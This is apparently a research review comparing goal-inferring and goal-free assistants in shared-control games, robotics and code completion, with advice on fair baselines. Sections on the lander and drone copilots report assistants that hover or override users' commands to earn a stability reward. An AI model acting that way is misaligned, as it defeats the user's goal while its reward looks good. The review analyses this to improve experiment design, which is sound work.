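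Part of that gap probably comes from the game, since Reddy and colleagues had strengthened the lander's legs to make crashes less likely, and Du and colleagues don't mention doing so. The copilots also differed. Du and colleagues gave theirs a memory of the player's last 20 inputs, although Reddy and colleagues had found that a copilot worked better when it reacted only to the current one. Du and colleagues also pretrained their copilot with a simulated pilot, which Reddy and colleagues didn't do. The bonus may therefore have made up for weaknesses that the original copilot didn't have.

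### A copilot with no reward for reaching the goal

Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, tested a copilot that fits the description "goal-free" much better. Its reward penalizes crashing, leaving the screen and using fuel, and encourages slow, upright flight. It contains nothing about where to land. The copilot adds a correction $a_r$ to the player's action $a_h$, and it learns to make the corrections as small as possible while keeping its expected total reward $J$ above a threshold $d$:

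$$\min_{\pi_r}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert a_r \rVert\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi_r) > d$$

The corrections need to be small because otherwise the copilot could avoid every crash by ignoring the player. The player decides where to go, and the copilot steps in when the lander is likely to crash on the way.

Sixteen people played with this copilot and with a placebo that never changed their actions, without being told which was which. With the real copilot they landed successfully about 90% of the time, and every participant did significantly better than with the placebo. The same copilot also helped them fly to a floating target, a task it had not been trained on. A copilot that has learned where landing sites tend to be could easily fail at this second task.

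Participants also rated the real copilot as more consistent than the placebo (p = 0.006), although the placebo did the same thing every time. Schaff and Walter suggest that people unfamiliar with the game's physics may have blamed the placebo for movements it didn't cause. Such ratings evidently reflect both the assistant's behavior and how the whole task feels.

The study compared goal-free assistance only with no assistance. It shows that this assistance can be much better than none when a task is difficult mainly because the machine is unstable, but it doesn't show whether inferring the landing site would have helped more. The 90% also can't be compared directly with results from the other two studies. Schaff and Walter caution against a strict comparison with Reddy and colleagues' results because players in their own study could vary the thrust continuously and had to land a craft with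 weaker legs.

### When the copilot refuses to land

A small increase in the empowerment bonus can be enough to cause the hovering that Du and colleagues saw when the bonus was too large. In an example with invented numbers, landing earns 100 and ends the game, hovering earns a bonus of $b$ at every step, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Hovering for the rest of a long game is worth about $100b$, so the copilot does better to land when $b$ is 0.9 but to stay in the air when $b$ is 1.1.

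The game penalizes players who run out of time, but the penalty comes too late to change this. A penalty of 100 counts for less than 0.01 when the copilot is 1,000 steps away from it.

A milder version of the problem appeared even at the weight that worked best. Participants' comments suggested that the copilot steadied the lander but left them with less control of the side thrusters. Most adapted by using the extra time to steer towards the flags.

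Goal-free objectives other than empowerment can also cause hovering. Schaff and Walter trained copilots for a simulated drone that has to reach a floating target. One copilot cut a simulated pilot's crash rate from 23.4% to 0.8%, but it cut the success rate from 67.6% to 6.0% because it held the drone steady instead of letting it travel. When another 16 people flew the drone with a better copilot, 11 crashed significantly less often, but only 7 reached the target significantly more often. Participants commonly observed that the copilot overrode their commands in order to stabilize the drone, which led to more games running out of time.

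In both cases, the copilot earns reward for keeping the machine steady, whether or not the person is making progress toward their goal. A designer who counted only crashes would have rated the worse drone copilot excellent.

### Finishing a programmer's code

Ellis and colleagues ran a double-blind study in which 18 people wrote Python programs with two assistants based on the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was trained with Empower, which teaches a model to write only the predictable part of a program. The other, called Base-20, had no extra training, and the researchers cut off its suggestions after 20 tokens. They chose Base-20 and Empower's threshold after the same pilot study.

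Each participant got one of two problems. In the first, a player walks around a grid with lava on some squares. In the second, a keyboard has special keys that change what appears, for instance by doubling every consonant. Participants worked on the problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each assistant, with the order of the assistants randomized.

Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said that they would most enjoy using the Empower assistant in practice (p = 0.015). That p-value comes from a one-sided test, which considers only the possibility that people prefer Empower. A two-sided test would give about 0.03. Eleven of the 18 thought its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The researchers also recorded what participants did with the suggestions:

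| Measure | Empower | Base-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower made 38% fewer suggestions than the other assistant. Participants accepted its suggestions at a 31% higher rate (p = 0.0002) and later deleted 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion (p = 0.012). All but one participant ranked Empower as the assistant whose work they had to delete less often.

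But Base-20's suggestions were almost twice as long, and length alone could explain much of this. A participant saw about 27,400 characters of suggested code from Base-20 and 9,100 from Empower (the number of suggestions multiplied by their average length). Longer suggestions take more time to read and have more room for mistakes. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% from Base-20, which would reverse the result for deletions. A version of the untrained model capped at about 10 tokens would have been a closer match in length.

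Although people accepted a higher share of Empower's suggestions, they accepted fewer in total, about 17 each compared with 21 from Base-20. It is unclear whether they got more done with Empower, because Ellis and colleagues report what people preferred and how they edited, but not how many solved the problem or how long they took.

Neither assistant asked questions or kept a list of possible goals. Ellis and colleagues had a reason to leave out an assistant that asks questions, since they wanted one that doesn't interrupt, but an assistant can infer a goal without asking. In the prompt, they even told the assistants to "try to infer what the human wants the next piece of code to be". The starter code also contained clues about the goal. For the lava problem, it included functions for reading a grid and a starting position, from which a capable model could have guessed a good deal about the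 task.

The order of the sessions may also have favored short suggestions. By the time participants used either assistant, they had spent 25 minutes on the same problem, so many probably knew what they wanted to write and needed help mainly with typing it. Someone starting an unfamiliar program might benefit more from a long suggestion that proposes an approach.

### Simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues also tested Empower with language models as the programmer, on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of competition problems. In each of up to 50 rounds, the assistant suggests code, and the simulated programmer accepts or rejects it and then writes up to 10 tokens of its own. The finished program succeeds only if it passes every test.

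This experiment had more baselines than the one with people. Some were untrained models, with and without a limit on length. Others were models that the researchers trained with supervised fine-tuning to write the next 10 or 20 tokens of a program, regardless of where that ended. The table shows how often the program succeeded when Google's Gemma-3-27B took the programmer's role. The standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points.

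| Assistant's model | Empower | Fine-tuned, 20 tokens | Fine-tuned, 10 tokens | Untrained, 10 tokens | Untrained, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% | 9.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 6.2% | 8.6% |

Empower outperformed the assistants with a 10-token limit, which suggests that it does more than keep suggestions short. With Llama-3.1-8B, the simulated programmer accepted similar shares of suggestions from Empower (67%) and from the untrained assistant with that limit (65%), but succeeded almost three times as often with Empower.

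Ellis and colleagues report in their summary an average gain of 192% over supervised fine-tuning, but the gains in the table over the assistants fine-tuned on 20 tokens are 107%, 151% and 93%, an average of 117%. The closest match to 192% is a single case from a second set of experiments, in which a larger Llama model played the programmer. The success rate with the Llama-3.1-8B assistant was 28.2% with Empower and 9.7% with fine-tuning, a gain of 191%. Empower's smallest lead in that set, 21.8% to 19.8% over an untrained Qwen3-8B assistant limited to 10 tokens, may be due to chance.

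Ellis and colleagues also calculated a score that takes the programmer's effort into account. An incorrect program scores 0, and a correct one scores

$$0.999^{\,0.1 \times \text{tokens read} + 0.5 \times \text{tokens written}}$$

A correct program that required reading 300 suggested tokens and writing 200 would score 0.88. Empower also averaged highest on this score with every assistant model and both simulated programmers.

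Several features of the simulation probably made cautious suggestions look better than they would in real use. The simulated programmer couldn't change code already in the program, so accepting one bad suggestion could ruin the attempt, whereas the people in the study could delete it. The assistants with extra training had also learned from solutions written by the same model that played the programmer, an advantage they wouldn't have with a programmer whose work they hadn't seen. The simulation also used a lower threshold for Empower than the study with people did, so the two experiments support the same general approach but tested different versions of the assistant.

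Ellis and colleagues don't report how often the simulated programmers succeeded on their own. If Gemma could solve more than 18% of the problems unaided, all of these assistants lowered its success rate, and Empower lowered it the least.

### Recent studies of goal inference with people

Robotics researchers have continued to test goal inference with people, usually against other ways of inferring goals or sharing control. *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025) describes a search-and-rescue task in which participants drove a small robot directly, with a method that predicts their intentions, and with a simpler rule-based form of shared control. Everyone drove directly first, so any improvement with the other two methods may be partly due to practice. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation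 Tasks* (2026) compares three ways of dividing control between a person and a robot that picks items out of a box. In the Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues, participants compared a goal-inferring assistant with an imitating one and a human expert. None of these comparisons included an assistant that maximizes empowerment or another goal-free measure.

The term "goal-free" can be misleading in this literature. *GUIDER* (2026) uses it for a method that infers intent and outputs a probability for each way the robot could grasp an object. Under this report's definition, an assistant that acted on those probabilities would be inferring goals.

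*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the scaling argument with people, because its robot arm starts without a list of goals. A language model repeatedly proposes goals, such as opening the oven, from a description of the scene. The robot updates the goals' probabilities from the person's joystick movements and assists only when one goal is above 80%. Even then, the robot's movement gets a weight of only 10% in the combined command. If the person's movements don't fit any proposed goal, the robot returns full control to the person, and the language model takes the mismatch into account when it proposes new goals.

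Fu and colleagues had twelve people use their system, two other assistants and a plain joystick. With the new system, participants finished tasks about as quickly and as often as with the joystick alone but spent less time steering, and 11 of the 12 preferred it. On tasks the robot hadn't prepared for, success reached 100% by the third attempt. Participants didn't get three attempts with the other assistants, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Fu and colleagues mention goal-agnostic copilots, including Schaff and Walter's, but didn't test any.

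Participants told one of the two other assistants their goal aloud, so it didn't have to infer it. It used a large pretrained model to choose the robot's movements, and participants complained that it often resisted their inputs. Eight of the 12 ranked it last, below both the plain joystick and an assistant that repeatedly inferred the wrong goal.

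## Which baselines a fair comparison needs

Participants in Fu and colleagues' study could rank an assistant below a plain joystick only because the joystick was included as a baseline. A baseline like this tests a rival to the researchers' preferred explanation. The table lists eight baselines and the explanation each can rule out.

| Baseline | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| No assistant | The person would have done as well alone. |
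| Random actions | Any activity by the assistant would have helped as much. |
| Oracle | The assistant did badly because the task was too hard for it, not because it didn't know the goal. |
| Inference that acts on its best guess | A simple guess at the goal would have worked as well. |
| The same beliefs with an expected-value rule | Inference lost only because it committed itself to one guess. |
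| Starting beliefs that never change (prior only) | The gain came from caution under uncertainty, not from dropping goals. |
| An assistant that asks | A question would have solved the problem. |
| A hybrid | A combination would have beaten both approaches. |

A study needs both of the first two baselines, because a random assistant can help or get in the way. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* reports that in the cramped Overcooked kitchen, the random assistant scored 69, reward inference 39 and AvE 5. It gives no score for the simulated cook alone. If the cook would have scored 30 alone, the random assistant helped a lot and reward inference helped a little, but if the cook would have scored 80, all three lowered the score.

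Another baseline is an assistant that chooses a goal at random and then pursues it competently. This is a stricter test than random movement because it shows how much of another assistant's success comes from knowing what the person wants rather than from skill at the task.

An oracle is informative only if it has the same abilities as the other assistants and has learned to use them, unlike the supervised assistants in Franzmeyer and colleagues' game of tag. The simplest way to build such an oracle is to take the inferring assistant, keep its planner and replace its beliefs with the true goal. Any difference between the two assistants' results then comes from their information about the goal.

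The two inferring assistants should likewise have the same beliefs and differ only in their decision rules. An expected-value rule, which weights every goal by its probability, takes little extra work if the system already rates each action under each goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses such a rule, choosing the action with the lowest expected cost across the inferred goals and plans.

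### Ten doors

Suppose a corridor has ten doors, a person wants to go through one of them, and an assistant has time to open three. A goal-free assistant values every set of three doors equally, so it opens the right one 30% of the time. An inferring assistant opens the three doors it thinks the person is most likely to want, which might include the right one 80% of the time.

The inferring assistant's list of candidates may leave out the right door. If the assistant always fails when that happens and succeeds 80% of the time otherwise, its success rate is $0.8(1-m)$, where $m$ is the probability that the door is missing. Goal-free help, which succeeds 30% of the time, becomes the better choice only when $m$ is above 62.5%.

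With 100 doors, goal-free help succeeds only 3% of the time. Inference would probably get worse too, since more doors are easier to confuse. But suppose that when the right door is on its list, inference ranks it in the top three only 20% of the time. It would still do better than goal-free help if the right door were on the list more than 15% of the time.

Suppose there is also a gate that opens every door at once and takes as long to open as three doors. The goal-free assistant opens the gate and succeeds every time, whether there are ten doors or 100. An inferring assistant with an expected-value rule does the same, because the gate is certain to work, while opening the three likeliest doors might fail. It succeeds even when its list leaves out the right door, as long as it is unsure which listed door is right. An assistant that acts on its best guess would open the door it considers likeliest,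 because that is quicker than opening the gate, and would then have too little time left for the gate.

Having many possible goals hurts both approaches unless one action serves many of them. When such an action exists, the goal-free assistant beats an assistant that infers the goal and acts on its best guess, but only ties with one that infers goals and uses an expected-value rule. If an experiment leaves out the expected-value assistant, readers would attribute the success to the goal-free objective, even though any cautious assistant could have achieved it.

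### An assistant that never updates its beliefs

The prior-only helper assigns a probability to each goal on a list and never changes those probabilities, whatever the person does. It applies the expected-value rule to these fixed probabilities. Its actions still depend on where the person is, because the value of an action depends on the current state.

The prior-only helper is the most important baseline because it separates two changes that goal-free methods usually make together: no longer estimating the goal, and choosing actions that would be useful for many goals. Suppose a goal-free assistant succeeds 90% of the time, and an assistant that infers the goal and acts on its best guess succeeds 60% of the time. If the prior-only helper also reaches 90%, the gain came from caution under uncertainty, since this helper is cautious but still reasons about goals. If it reaches only 60%, the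 goal-free objective contributed something beyond caution.

Du and colleagues' experiment with the trapped person had no prior-only helper, but we can work out roughly what one would have done. With every cell equally likely to be the goal, the helper would push a block away to let her out, because she could then reach more cells. If a block covered the cell next to her, the helper would do slightly better by pushing that block farther away. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal one step away is worth 0.9 to her and a goal two steps away is worth 0.81, so it is better to cover the more distant cell. As long as the penalty for pushing was almost zero, the helper would have uncovered her goal without inferring that she was waiting for it. It might well have matched the empowerment helper's 100% success rate.

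The prior-only helper is also a useful check on goal inference. Suppose people want one of the ten doors 40% of the time, another 20%, a third 10%, and one of the other seven the remaining 30%. A prior-only helper that knows these figures opens the three most popular doors and succeeds 70% of the time. If goal inference succeeds 80% of the time, watching this person adds only 10 percentage points. The other 40 points of goal inference's lead over the goal-free assistant come from knowing what people usually want.

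Some goal-free measures come very close to this baseline. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show that Heitzig and Potham's measure of power can be written as

$$I = \log_2 N + \log_2 P(\text{success})$$

where $N$ is the number of goals and $P(\text{success})$ is calculated as if all of them were equally likely. If ζ, the measure's setting for reliability, is 1, this is the person's average chance of reaching a goal. In a single choice between actions with certain results, a robot that maximizes $I$ would then pick the same action as a prior-only helper with equal probabilities. A larger ζ makes it favor goals she can reach reliably.

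Empowerment can differ much more. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximizing empowerment may prefer to give someone influence over things irrelevant to all her goals, even when it could have let her reach every one of them. In the corridor, suppose the assistant can either open the gate or repair a panel of six light switches. The gate gives her ten places to go, or 3.3 bits. The switches give her 64 patterns of light, or 6 bits, so an assistant that counts both kinds of outcome repairs the panel. A prior-only helper whose list contains only doors opens the gate. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' simulations of random one-step environments, the measures compared were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

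ESR learns from what the person does, so the more informative baseline is an assistant that updates its beliefs from the same behavior and uses an expected-value rule.

### Most of the baselines in one household

*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) included more of these baselines than any study described so far. In its simulated apartments, a person does a household task, such as setting a table or loading a dishwasher, while a helper tries to work out the task and speed it up. There are 661 possible goals, including 315 each for loading the dishwasher and stocking the fridge, because the objects can vary in kind and number.

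Their method, NOPA (neurally-guided online probabilistic assistance), uses a neural network to propose 20 goals from what has changed in the apartment. A planner predicts what the person would do next under each goal, and the helper discards a goal when she does something outside the predicted plan. It then looks for useful subgoals, such as getting a plate into her hands. If $p$ is the share of the remaining proposals that need a subgoal, and the person would take $L_M$ steps to reach it and the helper $L_H$, the value of helping is roughly

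$$p \cdot \max(L_M - L_H,\,0) - L_H$$

A further term discourages unnecessary changes to the home.

For example, suppose 18 of the 20 proposals include the person holding a plate, and getting one would take her 30 steps and the helper 8. Fetching the plate is worth 0.9 × 22 − 8 = 11.8. Only 10 proposals include the plate being on the kitchen table, which would take her 40 steps and the helper 15, so putting it there is worth 0.5 × 25 − 15 = −2.5. The helper therefore brings her the plate and lets her decide where it goes. If she then walks to the kitchen table and all 20 proposals come to include a plate there, putting one there is worth 10. The helper moves from broad to specific help as its beliefs change, without a separate goal-free objective.

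Puig and colleagues compared NOPA with an oracle, a helper that chose one goal at random, and a helper that acted on the network's most probable goal. Another helper used NOPA's proposals but took the most common first action among their plans. This vote ignores how much each action would help or hurt, so it is not an expected-value rule. If a move saves one step under 12 proposals but wastes 100 steps under each of the other 8, the vote still chooses it.

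Speedup here is the time the person takes alone divided by the time she takes with help, minus 1. The oracle reached a speedup of 1.29, which means that tasks took about 44% as long with its help as they took her alone. NOPA had the highest speedup of the helpers that didn't know the goal.

They also included a baseline called "Empowerment", which did poorly, and concluded that effective help requires inferring the goal as the task unfolds. But this baseline didn't measure the person's control over anything. At each step it drew 20 goals at random, planned for all of them and pursued the most common subgoal. It was therefore a prior-only helper, or close to one, so its low score is evidence against ignoring what people do but little evidence about AvE or ESR.

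This baseline also had less information than NOPA, whose network had learned from 6,000 recorded tasks which goals were common. The baseline drew its goals uniformly, which could mean that each of the 661 goals is equally likely, so that dishwasher and fridge goals make up 95% of the draws, or that each of the five types of task is equally likely, so that they make up 40%. A fairer prior-only helper would draw its goals from the 6,000 recordings without looking at what the person was doing. The gap between that helper and NOPA would show the value of watching the person.

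Drawing new goals at every step may have caused another problem, because the most common subgoal could change from one draw to the next. The helper might set off for a fork, then turn back for an apple. A helper with fixed beliefs would not switch subgoals for this reason.

In the simulations, the person followed the same built-in planner that NOPA used to predict her, so NOPA had an unusually good model of her behavior. Puig and colleagues therefore ran 40 trials in which ten participants worked alone or with one of three helpers: NOPA, the best-guess helper or the random-goal helper. The helpers ranked in the same order as in the simulations. NOPA's speedup didn't differ significantly from its simulated speedup (p = 0.40), although ten tasks are too few to rule out a moderate difference. No participant worked with the "Empowerment" baseline, so the experiment doesn't compare goal inference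 with goal-free assistance for real people.

### Asking the person

A goal-inferring assistant can also ask for the evidence it lacks. In the corridor, if asking "Which door?" and hearing the answer takes as long as opening one door, the assistant has plenty of time to open the right one. If the exchange takes as long as opening two doors, asking still beats inference's 80%, provided the assistant understands more than 80% of the answers. Increasing the number of doors to a hundred doesn't change this, because the person can name one just as easily. An assistant that asks may therefore be the strongest rival to goal-free help in the situations where supporters of goal-free help expect inference to fail.

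Asking the person what she wants helps little when the gate is available, because no answer would change what the assistant does. Asking also fails if she can't answer in time or doesn't yet know what she wants. For example, a programmer halfway through a function may know that the next line is wrong without being able to say what the right one is.

Ellis and colleagues (2025) object that clarifying questions break people's concentration and can make an assistant feel like a burden. An experiment could account for this burden with a score like the one they use for programming assistants, which reduces the value of a correct program for every token the programmer reads or writes.

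A question of 20 tokens with an answer of 5 would multiply the score by 0.9955. If she succeeds 18% of the time without the question, asking it improves the score if it raises her success rate above 18.1%. This threshold is low because the score counts only reading and writing, while the objection was about lost concentration. If we count each interruption as another 200 written tokens, the same question multiplies the score by 0.90, and her success rate has to rise above 20% for the question to be worth asking.

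The 200-token figure is invented, and an experiment would have to measure the real one. One way is to include an assistant that asks the same questions but ignores the answers. Comparing this assistant with one that never asks shows how much the interruptions hurt, and comparing it with one that uses the answers shows how much the information helps.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual training of language models discourages questions because it rewards single responses that people rate highly. They propose an assistance game for language models that would encourage questions, but leave it to future work. Their Minecraft assistant learns only from the builder's actions.

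Other researchers have begun to build assistants that ask questions, as in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). Ellis and colleagues cite *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) as work on when an assistant should ask and what about. But none of the goal-free methods discussed so far has been tested against an assistant that asks questions, so the evidence on this baseline remains indirect.

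Knowing the goal doesn't guarantee good help. The lowest-ranked assistant in Fu and colleagues' study knew the goal. When an assistant asks a person for her goal, it learns what she wants but not how she wants to get there. An experimenter should therefore use the same planner for the assistant that asks as for the other inferring assistants. Otherwise a poor result may reflect how the assistant moves more than the value of asking.

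### Combining the two approaches

Du and colleagues proposed hybrids, such as an assistant that infers the goal until it gets stuck and then switches to empowerment, but they did not test one on the grid. Their spacecraft copilot is a different kind of hybrid that adds the empowerment bonus to a reward for landing at the right site. Its success with players supports adding the two objectives, but is not evidence for switching between them.

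A hybrid that switches needs a way to tell when inference is failing. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) show why the obvious measure, the probability of the most likely goal, can fail. They recorded a robot arm moving efficiently towards a goal that was missing from its list. None of the listed goals explained the movement well, but rescaling the probabilities still raised one of them almost to 1. An assistant that relied on that probability would have taken all control away from the user and headed for the wrong place.

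This would also affect an assistant that uses all of its probabilities, as in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, unless something else in its input revealed the mismatch.

Zurek and colleagues' own method, CASA (confidence-aware shared autonomy), instead asks how well the best candidate explains the person's path. Let $D$ be the extra cost of that path, compared with the best path to the candidate goal. After $t$ time steps with $k$-dimensional actions, the robot's confidence in the goal is approximately

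$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{tk}{2D}$$

and the user's share of control is $1/\hat{\beta}$, up to a maximum of 100%. Suppose $t = 10$ and $k = 7$. If the user's path costs 7 more than the best one, $\hat{\beta}$ is 5 and she keeps 20% of the control. If it costs 70 more, $\hat{\beta}$ is 0.5 and she keeps all of it. When confidence is low for every goal on the list, the robot asks for demonstrations, learns a cost function from them and adds it to the list.

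Eleven people used a keyboard to steer a simulated robot arm with CASA, with no assistance, and with predict-then-blend, which follows the most likely goal. When the goal was on the list of candidates, CASA reduced effort (p < 0.0001) and error (p = 0.0013) compared with no assistance, and it did about as well as predict-then-blend.

Two other tasks, reaching a new place and pouring from a cup, were not on the list. For these, CASA required less effort than predict-then-blend (p = 0.0005) and led to less error (p = 0.005), but before it had learned the tasks it was almost indistinguishable from no assistance. After each participant gave five demonstrations of each task, CASA required less effort than steering without assistance (p < 0.0001), with the clearest benefit in pouring.

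Researchers have tested switching with people, but the fallback was to do nothing. *SARI* (2022) also returns control on unfamiliar tasks, and it caps the robot's confidence at 0.6 so that the user can always steer. To justify falling back on empowerment, a hybrid needs to beat one that switches at the same moments but returns control to the user. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that all of its advantage comes from stopping the wrong help.

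The switch can also happen when it shouldn't. Zurek and colleagues warn that their robot could mistake a very unsteady user for someone attempting a new task. That user would lose assistance when she may need it most. An empowerment fallback might help her by steadying the arm, so this is a good case for comparing the two fallbacks.

Empowerment could also serve as a tie-breaker. The assistant would rate actions by the expected-value rule and use empowerment to choose between those that come out nearly equal:

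$$\sum_g b(g)\,Q^R_g(s,a) + c\,\mathcal{E}(s')$$

where $\mathcal{E}(s')$ is the person's empowerment in the next state and $c$ is small. Suppose two actions both clear the way to rooms A and B, and one of them also opens room C, which is missing from the list. The expected-value rule can't separate them, but the second gives the person three rooms instead of two, or about 0.58 bits more. The tie-breaker chooses it and so gives her some protection against an incomplete list.

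When the actions are not exactly tied, this protection can lower her chance of reaching a known goal. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and $c$ is 0.1, the assistant would give up almost 6 percentage points of her chance of reaching A or B in order to open C. A smaller $c$ reduces this loss but lets smaller differences between known goals outweigh the extra room. None of the studies discussed so far tests this rule, so nobody has shown that it would beat an expected-value rule with "something else" added to the list.

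### Equal conditions

Even a full set of baselines can mislead if one method has better information or its designers put more work into it. The assistants should observe the same things, including the person's actions, practice with her for the same length of time, and start from the same description of the world. If the goal-free method counts cells on a map as possible outcomes, the goal-inference method should be able to treat those cells as possible goals.

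Both assistants should also have access to the same past data. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant used a collection of houses to learn what people tend to build. A goal-free assistant in the same game should be able to use that collection too, perhaps to learn which arrangements of blocks are worth keeping within the builder's reach. Otherwise the experiment would compare an assistant that has seen houses with one that hasn't.

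An assistant also has an advantage if it is given a model of how the world responds to actions. In the experiments with more blocks in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the goal-inferring assistant had such a model, while ESR learned from experience. ESR still won on the harder grids, so the unequal access can't explain its lead. If the goal-inferring assistant had won, we couldn't have told whether the inference or the model was responsible.

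Computation is easier to equalize. Puig and colleagues had every method that considers several goals use 20 of them, and a study could also limit the time per action. A study can also switch off a method's search after training, as Laidlaw and colleagues did. Training time should match as well, or the study should report how each method improves with more of it.

Tuning can make one of two equally good methods look better. With a success rate near 50% and 100 trials, chance alone moves a result by about 5 percentage points. If a designer tries ten equally good settings and reports the best result, the method will look about 8 points better than it is. A rival tested with only one setting gets no such advantage. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant that imitates human helpers, they searched 540 combinations of settings to give it a good chance against their own assistant. The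 final comparison should test the chosen settings on new trials, so that lucky results from the search don't count.

Designers also should not tune goal-free methods on the goals used in the test. A goal-free assistant in the corridor has no basis for choosing one set of three doors over another. But suppose its designer tries many versions and keeps the one with the highest success rate. If the test subjects mostly want the doors on the left, she will keep a version that opens those doors, and its settings will then contain an estimate of the goal.

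A designer can avoid this by choosing the settings on one group of goals and testing on another, such as doors in a different building. The inferring assistant should be allowed to learn its starting probabilities from the first group, since the goal-free method has also benefited from it. If the designer has no example goals, she can report results for the whole range of reasonable settings. A method that works across most of that range is a safer choice for a new user than one that works at a single value, because nobody will know the user's goal when choosing the setting.

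## Which tasks and measures would settle the choice

Good baselines can show which assistant did better on one task, but not whether it would do better on another. In the corridor with ten doors, adding a gate that opened every door changed the result. To find out when each approach is preferable, experimenters have to vary one feature of a task at a time and look for the point where the ranking changes.

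### Six features to vary

The number of goals probably matters less than the scaling argument implies. In *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?*, Szlam, Gray and colleagues (2019) noted that players could in principle want any arrangement of blocks, but expected their requests to fall within a tiny fraction of what is possible. If there are 10,000 possible goals and 90% of people want one of the same ten, the uncertainty is 4.8 bits, the same as with 28 equally likely goals. A benchmark should report this effective number of goals, 28, as well as the raw count. Raising the effective number should slow down an assistant that checks goals one by one, but it should also hurt a goal-free assistant whose actions each serve only a few goals, so the number alone doesn't clearly favor either approach.

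A benchmark also has to control how far one action can serve many goals. For a single choice among $N$ equally likely goals, we can measure this overlap as

$$\kappa = \frac{\max_a \sum_g Q_g(a)}{\sum_g \max_a Q_g(a)}$$

where $Q_g(a)$ is the value of action $a$ if the goal is $g$, and failing to help is worth 0. The top line is the best total from one action used for every goal, and the bottom line is the total from choosing the best action for each goal. An assistant that can open three of ten doors has a κ of 0.3, and one that can open the gate has a κ of 1, so knowing the goal would gain it nothing. In longer tasks, the prior-only helper's score divided by the oracle's gives a similar ratio. As κ rises, goal-free help should gain on an assistant that acts on its best guess and draw level with one that uses an expected-value rule.

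Goal-free assistance doesn't use a set of candidate goals, so it should also do relatively better when the true goal is often missing from the inferring assistant's set. But a goal-free assistant that counts only the places a person can reach has no reason to bring a blanket to someone who is cold. A fair benchmark would therefore include some tasks where the candidate set omits the true goal and others where the goal-free assistant's measure omits the relevant outcome.

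The benchmark needs tasks where mistakes are permanent and tasks where the person wants to do something permanent, such as gluing two parts together. In the first kind, an assistant that acts on its best guess about the person's goal should do worse than one that keeps options open. In the second, it should do better, because a goal-free assistant may try to preserve the options the person is giving up.

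Random slips should do little harm to an assistant that infers goals and expects such slips, but a consistent error is more dangerous. Someone who wrongly believes that the scissors are in the kitchen will walk straight there, and an assistant that doesn't allow for false beliefs will conclude that she wants something from the kitchen. An assistant that maximizes her potential empowerment ignores where she is walking, so this error can't mislead it. It should do worse with a person who fails to notice the doors it has opened.

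The effect of adding people is the hardest to predict, because earlier experiments found that both approaches can harm bystanders. Adding people should favor goal inference if the assistant is trying to help everyone, space is limited and the goals are compatible. An assistant that infers goals could let one person through a narrow hallway now and the other a moment later, while a goal-free assistant would also protect options that neither of them wants.

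### What existing tasks can show

No existing task varies all six features. The table describes the versions that researchers have used to test assistants.

| Task | Goals | Can one action serve many goals? | Is the true goal ever missing? | Can mistakes be undone? | How the simulated person errs | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle grid | Up to about 25 | Nearly always | Yes, in some trials | Yes | She doesn't | One, or two in related grids |
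| Overcooked | One | Not applicable | No | Not varied | Like recorded players | One |
| Minecraft building | Over 10<sup>400</sup> | Often for foundations, rarely for decoration | Not tested | Yes, in one action | Eight different models | One |
| Household tasks | 661 | Often, such as handing her a plate | Not tested | Yes | Her planning is limited | One |
| Code completion | No fixed list | For routine code, not for decisions | No list to omit it from | By real users, but not in the simulation | Like a language model | One |

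Researchers have already tried both approaches on the obstacle grid, but it needs tasks that require more knowledge of the goal. An experimenter could add several locked rooms and let the assistant open only some of them. Blocks that stick where they land would make mistakes permanent.

Overcooked can also run both kinds of assistant, but the game would need several recipes, and only the human cook could know which one a customer had ordered.

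The Minecraft game is the best place to vary overlap because Laidlaw and colleagues designed it to include forms of help that need different amounts of information about the goal. Scoring foundations and decorations separately would show where inference helps. The game still needs a goal-free assistant, and ESR is a reasonable candidate because it learns from practice and doesn't have to count every possible arrangement of 1,100 blocks. The test should include ships and bridges as well as houses.

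The household tasks come from Online Watch-And-Help, which Puig and colleagues developed from an earlier challenge, Watch-And-Help. The assistant in the earlier challenge watched a recording of someone doing a task before helping with the same task, but in the online version it has to work out the goal while helping. The benchmark already has an oracle and several inferring assistants, and its planner has settings for how rationally a simulated person behaves. It still needs breakable objects, goals outside its five types of task, and an assistant that measures the person's control.

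*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) improved goal inference on this benchmark by training small language models to propose several goals with probabilities, rewarding proposals that made the person's actions likely. Its best assistant sped up household tasks by 19.1%. A version that proposed only one goal at a time sped them up by 10.3%, and helping with a random goal slowed people down by 2.2%. These results support considering several possible goals, but they don't show whether an assistant needs to infer goals at all, because the study did not include a goal-free assistant.

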